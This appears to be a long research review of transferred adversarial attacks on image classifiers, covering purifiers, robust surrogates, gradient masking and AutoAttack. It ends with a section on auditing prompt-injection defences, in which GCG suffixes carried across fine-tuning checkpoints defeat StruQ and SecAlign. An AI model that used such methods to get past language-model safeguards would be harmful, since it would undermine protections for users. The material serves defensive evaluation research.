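DiffPure adds random noise to an image and then removes it with a diffusion model, an image generator that learns to turn noise into pictures. The noise masks fine perturbations, and the model tends not to restore them. The basic ensemble attack succeeded against DiffPure on 20.6% of images, but that figure includes some images that would have been misclassified without an attack, so the true rate is lower. The same attack succeeded on 93.8% of images against NRP, which is also a purifier, so purification by itself guarantees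 little.

The pattern of the perturbation also affects an attack's success. Translation-invariant attacks blur the gradient, which makes the perturbation smoother. On VGG-16, the blurred attack and plain MI-FGSM each succeeded on 57.9% of images, but with DiffPure as a defence, the blurred attack succeeded on 32.3% and MI-FGSM on 13.3%.

Hanrui Wang and colleagues measured how much protection a purifier gives when the attacker knows the classifier but ignores the purifier. They ran PGD against an ordinary ResNet-50 with a budget of 4/255, then put eight purifiers in front of the classifier. The attack's success rate fell from 100% to about 5% or 6% with four of the five diffusion purifiers, and to 24.8% with the fifth. Two simple filters and JPEG compression reduced it to between 19% and 33%. In their later experiments, attacks that took purification into account succeeded much more often.

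### Smaller budgets and chosen labels

Most transfer studies use a perturbation budget of 16/255 and count any wrong label as a success. Hanrui Wang and colleagues object that a perturbation this large may damage the image rather than exploit a weakness the surrogate and target share. They therefore repeated the attacks with a budget of 4/255 and also required the target to output a particular wrong label.

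| Attack | Any wrong label, 16/255 | Any wrong label, 4/255 | Chosen label, 16/255 | Chosen label, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 6.2% | 2.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| BFA | 51.4% | 6.9% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| MEF | 49.4% | 8.6% | 1.6% | 0.0% |
| OPS | 71.9% | 14.3% | 11.7% | 0.3% |

*Average success rates from an ordinary ResNet-50 against three other ordinary networks, from Hanrui Wang and colleagues. BFA and MEF are recent attacks designed to transfer well.*

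At 4/255, OPS still fooled the surrogate ResNet-50 on 96.4% of images, so the attack lost its strength only when transferred to other models. A transfer success rate measured at 16/255 is therefore a poor guide to the rate at 4/255.

Image damage is a less convincing explanation. PGD also used the full 16/255 and succeeded on only 6.2% of images, so a perturbation of that size doesn't cause many errors by itself. OPS must be finding patterns that affect other networks, even if it needs a large budget to make them strong enough. The stricter test may also slightly understate transfer, because images that every model classifies correctly are probably easier than average.

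It is hard to produce a chosen label with a transferred attack because the perturbation has to push the target model towards one particular class. In the benchmark, the basic ensemble attack produced the chosen label on at least 98.9% of images for three of its four surrogates, but on 0.0% for ViT and under 1% for the other transformers.

Newer methods do better when they have enough steps. L2T learns which image transformations to combine during the attack. Its adversarial images, made using a ResNet-50, caused ViT to predict the attacker's chosen label on 41.5% of images and Swin on 84.3%. The benchmark gives chosen-label attacks 300 steps, while Hanrui Wang and colleagues list only ten for their classifier experiments, which may be one reason their rates are so low. But L2T succeeded on only 0.2% of images against the adversarially trained network and 2.9% against the DiffPure defence.

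### Overfitting to the surrogate

Dong and colleagues found that extra attack steps can overfit a perturbation to the surrogate. In the benchmark, the iterative attack I-FGSM fooled its ResNet-50 surrogate on 99.6% of images, compared with 49.2% for single-step FGSM. On the other twelve targets, however, I-FGSM's average success rate was 21.7%, below FGSM's 28.7%. Adding momentum to I-FGSM raised its average to 33.1%.

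Alevcan, Ali and colleagues found a similar result in malware detection in *Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy Dilemma* (2026). Their target was a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees. It labelled program files using 30 numerical features, such as file size and the number of sections. A random forest has no useful gradients, so the researchers trained a small neural network to imitate its labels and attacked the network.

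FGSM did better than ten-step PGD at all eight budgets tested. Its success rate peaked at 52.9% and PGD's at 45.2%. Alevcan and colleagues conclude that PGD overfits the surrogate and recommend single-step attacks for routine testing.

Part of this lead comes from the size of the perturbations. FGSM moves every feature by the full budget, while PGD can move some features back and forth, and its perturbations were about 21% shorter. At a budget of 0.10, FGSM led by 9 points. But PGD's perturbations at 0.10 are about as long as FGSM's at 0.078, and FGSM at 0.075 led PGD at 0.10 by under 3 points. At the largest sizes, FGSM still led by almost 8 points after the same correction for length.

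The direct evidence of overfitting is also weak. Alevcan and colleagues report a transfer score, which is the success rate on the target divided by the success rate on the surrogate. Dividing the target success rates by these scores gives a surrogate success rate of about 66% for both attacks at every budget, which is implausible because they also report that success on the surrogate rises with the budget. The scores seem to use one fixed denominator, in which case they provide no information beyond the target success rates.

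The success rates include the random forest's 11.8% error on unmodified files, and they count both harmless files labelled as malicious and malware that goes undetected. The researchers changed only the features and did not build working programs with those features. The study covers a single pair of models, so it modestly supports the pattern in the image benchmark. Even if FGSM transfers better than PGD, it is a poor choice as the main test because momentum-based and newer methods transfer better than either.

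### Robust networks as surrogates

Perturbations computed on the 2017 networks adversarially trained with single-step attacks fooled ordinary networks less often than perturbations from ordinary surrogates did. *Defense That Attacks* reports the opposite for its adversarially trained networks. The study computed perturbations on four small adversarially trained surrogates and four small ordinary ones, using MIG, an attack that averages gradients along a path from a black image to the real one and adds momentum.

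| Targets | Clean accuracy | Under attack from ordinary surrogates | Under attack from adversarially trained surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.3% | 32.9% | 26.6% |
| Adversarially trained | 64.3% | 48.1% | 13.2% |

*Average accuracy of eight large ImageNet networks of each kind at a budget of 16/255, from* Defense That Attacks.

The adversarially trained surrogates did more damage to both kinds of target, and they lowered accuracy by about the same amount in each, 51 or 52 points. The targets that fell to 13.2% had started with lower accuracy.

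There were exceptions when the surrogate and target came from the same model family. Attacks made with an ordinary DenseNet-121 reduced an ordinary DenseNet-201 to 8.5% accuracy, compared with 12.0% for attacks made with an adversarially trained DenseNet-121. The ordinary surrogate was also better between two sizes of EfficientNet and between two sizes of vision transformer. An attacker who knows the target's family may therefore do better with an ordinary surrogate.

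These results differ from the 2017 result mostly because the networks were trained differently. Single-step training had left the earlier networks with misleading gradients. *Defense That Attacks* used networks from free adversarial training, which takes several attack steps on each batch, and their gradients still point towards perturbations that work. These networks also kept some accuracy under direct PGD-20. For example, the DenseNet-121 classified 63.5% of clean images correctly and 33.3% under PGD-20 at 2/255.

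These networks are also only slightly robust. Their training budget was 2/255, an eighth of the budget in the transfer test, and none of the 36 networks kept more than 12.8% accuracy under PGD-20 at 5/255. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) had already found in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* that slightly robust networks make good surrogates. They used public ResNet-50s, trained by other researchers to resist perturbations of different lengths, for chosen-label attacks at a budget of 16/255.

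| Perturbation length in training | DenseNet-121 | Xception | ViT | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary) | 77.9% | 45.9% | 3.9% | 0.4% |
| 0.1 | 84.0% | 77.2% | 33.4% | 11.2% |
| 1 | 67.0% | 56.1% | 36.0% | 26.7% |

*Rates at which the target gave the chosen label, from Springer and colleagues. The first two targets are convolutional. CLIP is a transformer-based model trained to match images with captions.*

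If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a perturbation of length 0.1 spread evenly over a 224-by-224 colour image changes each value by less than a tenth of one brightness level. But training on such tiny perturbations raised the success rate on ViT from 3.9% to 33.4%. Increasing the length from 0.1 to 1 raised the success rate only slightly on ViT, more than doubled it on CLIP, and lowered it on the convolutional networks. At lengths well above 1, success fell further.

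Springer and colleagues suggest that a very robust surrogate does not use many of the fragile features that ordinary targets rely on, so an attack made with it does not change those features. Attacks on adversarially trained targets, which rely less on fragile features, kept improving as the surrogate became more robust.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, explain the peak as a trade-off between two properties. One is the similarity of the surrogate's and target's gradients, and the other is the smoothness of the surrogate's loss:

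$$S = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\nabla_x L_s \cdot \nabla_x L_t}{\|\nabla_x L_s\|\,\|\nabla_x L_t\|}\right], \qquad \sigma = \mathbb{E}\big[\lambda_{\max}(\nabla_x^2 L_s)\big]$$

$S$ is the average cosine between the two gradients. $\sigma$ is the average of the surrogate loss's largest curvature in any direction, so a smoother network has a smaller $\sigma$. A larger training budget makes the surrogate smoother, which helps transfer, but also makes its gradients less similar to those of an ordinary target, which hurts it. As the budget grows, transfer improves at first, then declines once the drop in similarity outweighs the gain in smoothness.

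Zhang and colleagues also adapted a theorem that gives a lower limit on the chance of transfer. The limit falls as $\sqrt{2-2S_{\min}}$ grows, where $S_{\min}$ is the lowest similarity on any image. This term is the distance between the two gradients on that image after each is scaled to length 1. It is 0 when they point the same way and about 1.4 when they are at right angles. Because the theorem uses the worst image, the limit is far too low to predict actual success rates, but the theorem shows why a smooth surrogate isn't enough.

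Zhang and colleagues think similarity falls because adversarial examples don't look like natural data to a network, so training on them teaches it a slightly different task. If so, other changes to the training data should also reduce similarity. They tried four common kinds of augmentation, including mixing two images and cutting out patches. All four reduced gradient similarity, generally more with stronger augmentation, and made the surrogates worse. Their best surrogates combined sharpness-aware minimization, which preserves similarity well, with a penalty on input gradients, which improves smoothness.

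Transfer also depends on the attack's budget, and a strongly robust surrogate may need a large one to produce perturbations that transfer well. At 4/255, PGD fooled the robust ResNet-50 of Hanrui Wang and colleagues on only 32.2% of images when attacking it directly, and just 5.6% of the perturbations transferred to an ordinary ResNet-50. At 16/255, PGD perturbations made on a robust Swin transformer fooled four ordinary networks on an average of 78.5% of images, compared with 6.2% for those made on an ordinary ResNet-50. This comparison is imperfect because the two surrogates also differ in architecture.

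### Shared weaknesses within a family of defences

If robust networks learn similar features, their remaining weaknesses may be similar too. Hanrui Wang and colleagues warn that an attacker who breaks one public defence may then be able to break private defences of the same kind. They tested this on adversarially trained classifiers and on purifiers.

Researchers mapped whether each classifier's gradient was positive, negative or close to zero at each pixel. Maps from ordinary networks had almost nothing in common with each other or with those from robust networks. Maps from different robust networks agreed more often than expected by chance, even when the architectures differed. FGSM uses the sign of the gradient at each pixel, so this agreement determines how much of a step computed on one network remains effective against another.

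PGD attacks transferred between the four robust classifiers succeeded on only 5.8% of images on average at 4/255, partly because direct attacks on these networks also fail most of the time. PGD examples made on the robust Swin transformer fooled the robust ViT on 13.6% of images, compared with 42.0% for a direct attack on the ViT, which is a transfer ratio of 0.32. Ordinary networks had much lower ratios in these tests, so the robust classifiers do share a weakness, although an attack on one rarely fools another at this budget. At 16/255, the average success rate between robust classifiers rose to 37.2%.

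The results for purifiers are more alarming. The attack, PGDTransfer, runs PGD through a small diffusion purifier and the classifier together. At each step it averages the loss over five random runs of the purifier, so the perturbation doesn't depend on a single draw of noise. With a perturbation budget of 4/255, it got past DiffPure on 63.6% of images and past another diffusion purifier, SSNI, on 91.2%. PGD on the classifier alone succeeded on about 6% of images against each.

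However, the surrogate and target systems used the same ResNet-50 classifier, and the attacker knew its parameters, so only the purifier was unknown. The reported average of 80.4% includes the classifier with no purifier, but is still 79.5% without that case. Hanrui Wang and colleagues kept the classifier fixed to isolate the purifiers' effect, and they point out that sharing a classifier doesn't by itself guarantee transfer. When they used a simple averaging filter as the surrogate purifier, the attack got past DiffPure on only 7.4% of images. They reason that a weak purifier leaves many pixels open to attack, and a stronger one then smooths those pixels out.

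Their experiment shows that hiding the choice of purifier gives little protection if the classifier is public. A company that keeps both private is better protected, though how much better has not been measured.

They found a similar pattern in a model that answers questions about pictures. Attacks on an ordinary CLIP image encoder transferred to robust encoders at most 0.6% of the time. Attacks transferred between three robust encoders 6.0% to 11.8% of the time, while direct attacks succeeded about 13% or 14% of the time. Here too, the surrogate and target were identical apart from the image encoder.

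### Predicting whether one attack will work

An average success rate is enough for an attacker who can try thousands of images, but less useful to one with a single attempt, such as a person trying to get past an airport's face recognition system. Katzir and Elovici (2021), in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, argue that even an 80% chance of success is too low for such attackers, and that nobody can reliably predict the result for a single input.

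Researchers trained 102 networks on CIFAR-10 with the same architecture and data, differing only in their random starting parameters. Two served as surrogates and the other 100 as targets. For each of 100 images, they made 100 perturbations on each surrogate, using matched attack settings. They tested whether a perturbation from the first surrogate and its counterpart from the second would both succeed or both fail on a target.

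The two agreed 80% of the time, but mostly because both failed. Among examples that had fooled at least one target, they agreed only 27% of the time, or 14% when success required the target to give the same wrong label as the surrogate. The surrogate's random starting parameters were therefore enough to change many of the outcomes.

Success on one kind of target was also a poor predictor of success on another. In a test with handwritten digits, perturbations from a convolutional network fooled other convolutional networks 8% of the time and random forests 74% of the time, and the correlation between success on the two was only 0.24. The attacks probably transferred better to the different kind of model because the random forests were much easier to fool.

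It is sometimes possible to predict whether a transferred attack will succeed, so Katzir and Elovici's description of this as "practically impossible" is too strong. Their attack searches for examples very close to the surrogate's decision boundary, where one class changes to another, so a slight shift of that boundary in the target is enough to make an example fail. Attacks that push further past the boundary are more reliable. Some attacks using checkpoint ensembles succeed on 99% of CIFAR-10 images, which makes their outcome easy to predict.

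Their results also suggest a way to improve predictions. On the digits, perturbations of the same image had similar success rates, with a standard deviation of 0.02, compared with 0.18 across all images. An attacker could train several networks, find the images that transfer well between them, and use only those. Success still wouldn't be certain, and the method would help less if the attacker had to use one particular image or didn't know what kind of model the target was.

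### Commercial vision services

Commercial services are harder to study because outsiders don't know the architecture, training data or defences. In 2016, Papernot and colleagues attacked classifiers on Amazon and Google, but they had created those classifiers themselves, so the results don't show how well an attack would transfer to a company's own model.

Zhang and colleagues report that their improved surrogates also worked against three commercial platforms. They also discuss an earlier, more pessimistic large-scale study of transferred attacks in real-world settings. That study found that a surrogate's properties interact so chaotically that an attacker can find a good surrogate only by trial and error. Neither adversarial training nor data augmentation correlated strongly with success.

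Zhang and colleagues dispute this because their own experiments show clear effects of both. For adversarial training, the two findings may be compatible. If small training budgets help and large ones hurt, a study that groups them together could find almost no effect. But in the trade-off between smoothness and gradient similarity, an attacker can measure only smoothness in advance. Gradient similarity depends on the hidden target as well as the surrogate, so attacking an unfamiliar service requires some trial and error.

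## Published defences retested with direct and transferred attacks

Developers can compute gradients on their own classifiers, unlike an attacker targeting a commercial vision service, but many papers that propose a defence still include transferred attacks in their tests. When other researchers retested published defences between 2018 and 2020, they found that a successful transferred attack can show that a direct attack was badly made, but a failed one is almost no evidence that the defence works.

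### Why the direct attack should do better

A perfect direct attack does at least as well as any transferred attack with the same budget, because an attacker who knows the target can also use a surrogate. Carlini and colleagues call white-box attacks "a strict super-set" of black-box attacks, which don't use the target's parameters, and conclude that white-box attacks "should perform strictly better". This is slightly too strong, since both kinds can succeed on every image when the network has no defence.

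Their checklist for evaluators uses this rule as a test. The evaluator runs a transferred attack and checks that it succeeds less often than the direct one. If it doesn't, the evaluator should find out why the direct attack failed on the images where only the transferred attack succeeded.

Direct and transferred attacks should be compared image by image. Suppose a direct attack fools a classifier on 50 of 100 images and a transferred attack fools it on 30. The direct attack has the higher success rate, as expected, but if it failed on five of those 30 images, the two attacks together fool the classifier on 55, so robust accuracy is at most 45%, not 50%.

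If a transferred attack does worse than the direct attack, the direct attack may be good, or the surrogate may be too different from the target. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) point out in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* that a network with no robustness can score anywhere from zero to its clean accuracy under a transferred attack, depending on the surrogate.

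Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend a surrogate that is as similar as possible to the defended model and is trained on the same data. They also suggest trying the defended model without its defence, a strong adversarially trained network, and several surrogates at once. They don't mention checkpoints, but a checkpoint of the defended model fits their advice well.

### The defences of ICLR 2018

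Athalye and colleagues retested nine of the 13 defence papers at the 2018 machine-learning conference ICLR. These nine claimed, without a mathematical guarantee, that their defences were robust to direct attacks. The retest left out ensemble adversarial training because Tramèr and colleagues had claimed only that it resists transferred attacks. Seven of the nine defences masked their gradients. New attacks reduced the accuracy of six of these to below 10% and succeeded on 45% of images against the seventh, Defense-GAN.

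One of the six was thermometer encoding, which replaces each pixel value $x$ with a list of $l$ zeros and ones:

$$\tau(x)_k = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } x > k/l \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With ten levels, a brightness of 0.66 becomes the list 1111110000. A tiny change to the pixel usually leaves the list unchanged, so the gradient with respect to the pixel is zero almost everywhere and ordinary PGD can't use it. The defence's developers designed an iterative attack for the encoded values and used it for adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, the resulting network kept 80% accuracy under this attack with a perturbation limit of 0.031 (about 8/255).

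In their own evaluation, a transferred attack had already done better than the direct one, which was a warning sign. Perturbations computed on a standard adversarially trained network lowered the accuracy to 67%.

Athalye and colleagues then built a better direct attack. Their technique, backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), runs the image through the real encoding to get the network's output. When it computes the gradient, it replaces each sudden step in the encoding with a ramp:

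$$\hat\tau(x)_k = \min\big(\max(x - k/l,\, 0),\, 1\big)$$

The ramp has a slope, so the gradient can pass through it to the pixels. It is only approximately right, but over many steps it is good enough. This attack reduced the network's accuracy to 30%, well below the 47% that PGD training keeps without any encoding. The transferred attack had revealed the problem but found only 13 of the 50 missing points. (Without adversarial training, the encoded network fell to 0%.)

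Athalye and colleagues list four other signs of gradient masking: single-step attacks do better than iterative ones, random search finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss, allowing larger perturbations doesn't raise the success rate, and an attack with no limit on perturbation size fails to reach 100% success. They warn that these signs may not catch every case.

The two defences that did not mask their gradients were PGD training and cascade adversarial training. Cascade adversarial training computes iterative attacks on one trained network and adds the results to the training data of a second network, which otherwise trains on single-step examples. Athalye and colleagues couldn't improve on the developers' own attack against it, but that attack had already reduced its accuracy to 16% at a perturbation budget of 0.015. PGD training keeps over 70% accuracy at that budget.

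### Attacks without gradients

Uesato and colleagues approached masking differently, by estimating the gradient from the network's outputs alone. Their attack, SPSA, changes every pixel at once by a small amount $h$, up or down at random, and measures how the attacker's objective $J$ responds. With $n$ random patterns $v_i$ of plus and minus ones, the estimate is

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{J(x+h v_i) - J(x-h v_i)}{2h}\, v_i$$

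The attack then takes a step using this estimate, brings the image back within the budget, and repeats. Because $h$ isn't vanishingly small, minor irregularities in the loss can distort the estimate less than they distort the exact gradient. The attack also works if part of the model has no gradient.

| Defence | First test | Accuracy | Stronger test | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixelDefend | Transferred FGSM | 75% | SPSA | 10% |
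| JPEG compression | Transferred PGD | 15% | SPSA | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Transferred from 21 fixed patterns | 36% | Direct, averaged over the randomness | 1% |
| HGD | Transferred from the undefended network | 75% | Direct PGD | 0% |
| PGD training | Direct PGD | 47% | SPSA | 51% |

*Results from Uesato and colleagues. PixelDefend and PGD training were on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the others on ImageNet at 2/255.*

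HGD, the winner of the 2017 competition, is the clearest example of how little a failed transferred attack proves. Its developers had described their test as white-box, but they computed the perturbations on the classifier without its denoiser, which is itself a neural network with usable gradients. Uesato and colleagues ran ordinary PGD on the denoiser and classifier as a single network and reduced its accuracy to zero.

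The adversarially trained network in the last row served as a control. SPSA was weaker than PGD on this network, as the rule predicts, and SPSA succeeded where PGD had failed on only 0.2% of images. An image-by-image comparison should give a result like this when the direct attack is nearly as strong as possible.

### Nine defences against attackers with surrogates

In *Beware the Black-Box*, Mahmood and colleagues (2020) retested nine recent defences using transferred attacks. They argue that robustness to direct attacks doesn't always imply robustness to black-box ones. This is consistent with the rule from Carlini and colleagues, which concerns the *best* direct attack, because Mahmood and colleagues are writing about the direct attacks that people actually run, which can fail because of gradient masking.

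They tested two kinds of attacker on CIFAR-10 and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothing. The "pure" attacker trains a surrogate on the original training images and labels. The "adaptive" attacker replaces those labels with ones obtained by querying the defended system, much as Papernot and colleagues did against MetaMind, so its surrogate learns to imitate the defence as well as perform the task. The adaptive attacker had between 1% and 100% of the training images. Both attackers used six methods to compute perturbations, including FGSM, PGD and MI-FGSM.

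The measure was the gain over an undefended network under the same attack:

$$A = D - V$$

where $D$ is the accuracy of the defended network on the adversarial examples and $V$ that of the undefended one. On each dataset, seven of the nine defences gained less than 25 points under every attack by the strongest adaptive attacker. Some did slightly worse than no defence.

The exceptions on CIFAR-10 were BUZz and The Odds are Odd, which gained 66.7 and 31.9 points against MI-FGSM. BUZz runs several networks on differently transformed copies of an image and rejects the image as adversarial unless all the networks give the same label. The Odds are Odd adds noise to copies of the image and applies a statistical test to the network's outputs. Rejection also leaves an adaptive attacker with less data to train the surrogate, because rejected images get no usable label. On Fashion-MNIST, the exceptions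 were BUZz and BaRT, which applies random transformations to each image.

These gains came with lower accuracy on clean images. The version of BUZz with eight networks lost 17 percentage points on CIFAR-10, and a version of BaRT lost 15 on Fashion-MNIST. With all ten of its groups of transformations, BaRT classified only about 48% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, and it usually did worse under attack than an undefended network.

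As with $A_w$ in gray-box training, the low scores are stronger evidence than the high ones. The Odds are Odd had already failed against a direct attack in which other researchers ran PGD with an objective designed to get past its statistical test.

The gain also depends on the attacker. When the adaptive attacker had only 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images, a two-network version of BUZz gained 10.3 points. The gain was probably limited because attacks built on a poor surrogate do little harm to the undefended network, which leaves less for the defence to improve.

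### Weak transfer as evidence against masking

Some researchers have taken a weak transferred attack as a sign that their defence doesn't mask its gradients. Reddy, Pant and colleagues (2020), in *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Adversarial Robustness*, modified image classifiers to work more like primate vision. One version samples the image densely around a point of focus and sparsely elsewhere, as the retina does. The other combines crops of several sizes around that point. At perturbation budgets up to 0.02, the two mechanisms raised accuracy under PGD by up to about 30 points.

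To test for gradient masking, Reddy and colleagues computed perturbations on a standard ResNet and applied them to the modified networks. These perturbations did far less damage than direct PGD, which the researchers took as evidence that the gradients were not masked. But a standard ResNet processes images differently from either modified network, so its perturbations might have transferred poorly whether or not the gradients were masked. Perturbations computed on an earlier checkpoint of the modified network, or on a second copy trained from another random seed, would have been a more demanding test.

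Reddy and colleagues' other tests are better evidence. Direct PGD was also more effective than FGSM and an attack that uses only the predicted labels, and it reduced accuracy to 0% at a budget of 0.5. Severe masking is therefore unlikely. It is less certain that PGD found most of the adversarial examples, since most of the experiments used only five steps. When some experiments used 20 steps, the modified networks' lead over the ordinary ones hardly changed.

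A more recent example is *Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense via Trust-Based Raw Override and Confidence-Adaptive Bit-Depth Reduction* (2025). Two query-based attacks succeeded against its malware detector 24.3% and 18.7% of the time, and an adaptive attack 31.5% of the time. The paper treats consistent results across attack types as a sign of "genuine robustness rather than gradient masking".

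However, results can be consistent and still be wrong. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (Gomes, 2022) ran the same attacks on many CIFAR-10 networks. Its check compares PGD with SPSA rather than with a transferred attack, but the logic is the same.

| Network | FGSM | PGD | SPSA | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 35.0% | 29.5% | 39.0% | 27.5% |
| FGSM training after catastrophic overfitting | 73.0% | 0.0% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
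| Gradient clipping | 54.0% | 11.5% | 41.0% | 0.0% |
| Feature Scatter | 71.5% | 67.5% | 67.0% | 39.0% |
| Adversarial Interpolation | 76.0% | 73.5% | 73.0% | 39.0% |

*Accuracy at a budget of 8/255, from Gomes. Gradient clipping limits the size of parameter updates during otherwise ordinary training.*

PGD and SPSA give almost identical accuracies on the last two networks, but AutoAttack reduces both networks' accuracy to 39%. The gradient clipping network passes the check easily because PGD is far stronger than SPSA, but it has no robustness. Adversarial Interpolation showed other signs of a problem. Doubling the budget lowered its accuracy under PGD by only 3.5 points, and PGD with an unlimited budget still left 4% of images correctly classified.

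### AutoAttack and adaptive attacks

AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein introduced in 2020, runs its four attacks in order, each on the images that have survived so far:

1. PGD with automatic step sizes, which raises the cross-entropy loss.
2. The same attack with a different loss, the difference of logits ratio.
3. FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label.
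4. Square, which changes square patches at random positions, as Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues describe in *Square Attack*.

The second loss deals with a common cause of masking. In its basic form it is

$$-\frac{z_y - \max_{i\neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

where $z_y$ is the logit of the correct class, and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. If a network gives the correct class a logit of 10 and the next two classes 7 and 2, the loss is −0.375. Multiplying every logit by ten doesn't change any prediction, but it shrinks the cross-entropy from about 0.05 to about $10^{-13}$, where rounding errors can wipe out the gradient. The ratio stays at −0.375.

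Square uses no gradients, so it can test models whose gradients are useless for other reasons. According to *Auto-ART* (2026), Croce and Hein retested more than 50 defended models with AutoAttack and found lower robust accuracy than originally reported in all but one case, often by more than ten points.

AutoAttack is the same for every defence, whereas an *adaptive attack* is one that somebody designs after studying a particular defence. Uesato and colleagues give a simple example. One proposed detector used a generative model to estimate how probable an image was and rejected improbable ones. It caught 99.7% of ordinary PGD examples while rejecting 1% of clean images. The adaptive attack minimized

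$$J(x) + \lambda\,\ell(x)$$

where $J$ falls as the classifier gets closer to a mistake, $\ell$ is large for improbable images, and $\lambda$ balances the two. The detector caught none of the resulting images. Carlini and colleagues consider such attacks the most important part of an evaluation and think that tests without them have "very limited utility".

Adaptive attacks require skill and time, and the people who propose a defence may not find the one that breaks it. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) note that several defences whose developers had tried adaptive attacks were still broken by new ones. In response, they built a public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack as its standard test and excludes models on which AutoAttack is unreliable. A model must have generally nonzero gradients, give the same output every time for the same input, and run no optimization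 loop when it classifies an image. Thermometer encoding, random resizing and PixelDefend would each break one of these rules.

RobustBench also accepts results from outside attacks and lists the lowest known robust accuracy for each model. For the adversarially trained networks at the top, these attacks have lowered the scores only slightly. In 2021, the leading CIFAR-10 network scored 66.58% under AutoAttack at 8/255 and 66.56% after its developers added another attack. *Initial Query*, a page on Nicholas Carlini's website, has a copy of the RobustBench table, apparently from about 2024, in which the top score is 71.07%.

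The project has since become less active. The leaderboard's code had gone 11 months without an update when Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, recorded it in February 2026. But researchers still rely on the leaderboard, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) calls it the reference benchmark. AutoAttack is also used outside the leaderboard. For example, *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) cites the checklist by Carlini and colleagues and runs AutoAttack at several budgets on 1,024 images.

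Neither tool provides a settled method for testing the models that RobustBench excludes. *Auto-ART* describes reliable evaluation as "contested and evolving". It cites work showing that some tests of diffusion purifiers overstated the purifiers' robustness because they used faulty gradients and purified each image only once. It also reports that TRADES can mask gradients under some training settings, so even a well-established method needs checking.

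### What transferred attacks are still good for

None of AutoAttack's four components is a transferred attack. One of them, Square, replaces the transferred attacks that evaluators once used. It runs directly on the target, so evaluators don't need to find a good surrogate. For an ordinary deterministic classifier, a transferred attack is now mostly an extra check that takes little effort.

Transferred attacks are more useful for defences with random or non-differentiable parts. Carlini and colleagues report that randomness is the most common reason query-based attacks fail, because the outputs change from one query to the next. Mahmood and colleagues chose transferred attacks partly for this reason. Computing a perturbation on a surrogate requires neither gradients from the target nor consistent outputs over many queries, so it can expose a flaw when both PGD and Square work poorly. *Adversarial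 Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still lists transferred attacks among those that often defeat masked defences.

A transferred attack can also be the main test of a defence meant to resist only transferred attacks, such as PubDef. The evaluator then has to use many strong surrogates, because the test is only as strong as the best of them.

For defences that are claimed to resist direct attacks, the most informative result is the list of images on which only the transferred attack fools the model. The evaluator can use the successful perturbation for each image as the starting point for a stronger direct attack.

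## Auditing language-model defences with fine-tuning checkpoints

Prompt injection is an attack on language models that read emails, web pages or other outside text while working for a user. The attacker hides an instruction in that text, and the model follows it as if the user had given it. Developers try to prevent this by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further, on examples where the right response ignores the hidden instruction.

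Yang, Stevanoski and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users*, tested defended language models using the checkpoints from their fine-tuning. They carried an attack from one checkpoint to the next until it reached the finished model. On one defended model, this worked for 88% of prompts, compared with 12% for an equally long search on the finished model alone.

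### The defences and the standard search

The audit covers two published defences. StruQ separates the user's request from outside text with special markers and trains the model to imitate correct responses. SecAlign trains the model on pairs of responses, one that answers the user and one that obeys the injection, to raise the probability of the first relative to the second. The paper that introduced it, *SecAlign* (2024), reported attack success rates of 1% and 8% under the strongest attacks and suggested that language models may therefore be easier to secure than image classifiers.

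The usual test for these defences is GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so an attacker can't change the input by a tiny amount as PGD changes a pixel. GCG instead adds a short suffix, usually 20 tokens, and improves it by swapping tokens. At each step it uses the gradient to shortlist replacements, tries a batch of them, and keeps the one that makes the attacker's chosen output most probable. If $p$ is the prompt, $s$ the suffix and $y^*$ the chosen output, the search tries to maximize

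$$f(s;\theta) = \log P_\theta(y^* \mid p, s)$$

The search often gets stuck, and its success depends heavily on the suffix it starts from.

### From checkpoint to checkpoint

The audit uses GCG unchanged but gives it a better starting point. The auditor first attacks the original, undefended model, where the search nearly always succeeds. The auditor then attacks each checkpoint in order, up to the finished model, starting each search from the suffix found on the previous model. The search runs for at most 1,000 steps on each checkpoint. If it stalls, the auditor carries the best suffix so far to the next checkpoint.

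The last round runs on the finished model, so a success is a direct attack on that model. The checkpoints only supply the starting point for that round. ATTA builds up perturbations for image classifiers in much the same way during training.

| Defence | Model | Direct search, 500 steps | Direct search, as many steps as the audit | Audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StruQ | Llama 3 8B | 26% | 50% | 100% |
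| StruQ | Mistral 7B | 88% | 90% | 100% |
| StruQ | Qwen2 1.5B | 48% | 52% | 90% |
| SecAlign | Llama 3 8B | 6% | 12% | 88% |
| SecAlign | Mistral 7B | 18% | 22% | 96% |
| SecAlign | Qwen2 1.5B | 32% | 32% | 84% |

*Attack success rates on 50 prompts, from Yang and colleagues. The injected instruction told the model to print a particular word.*

Yang and colleagues summarize this as a rise from near zero to as high as 96%, but the "near zero" comes mainly from the defences' own papers, which reported attack success rates of 0% and 1% for SecAlign on Llama and Mistral, and 4% and 15% for StruQ. The original code computed the attack's loss with one prompt format and tested the result with another, which probably made the attack look weaker than it was. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) also found a large gap between its GCG results and the published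 ones.

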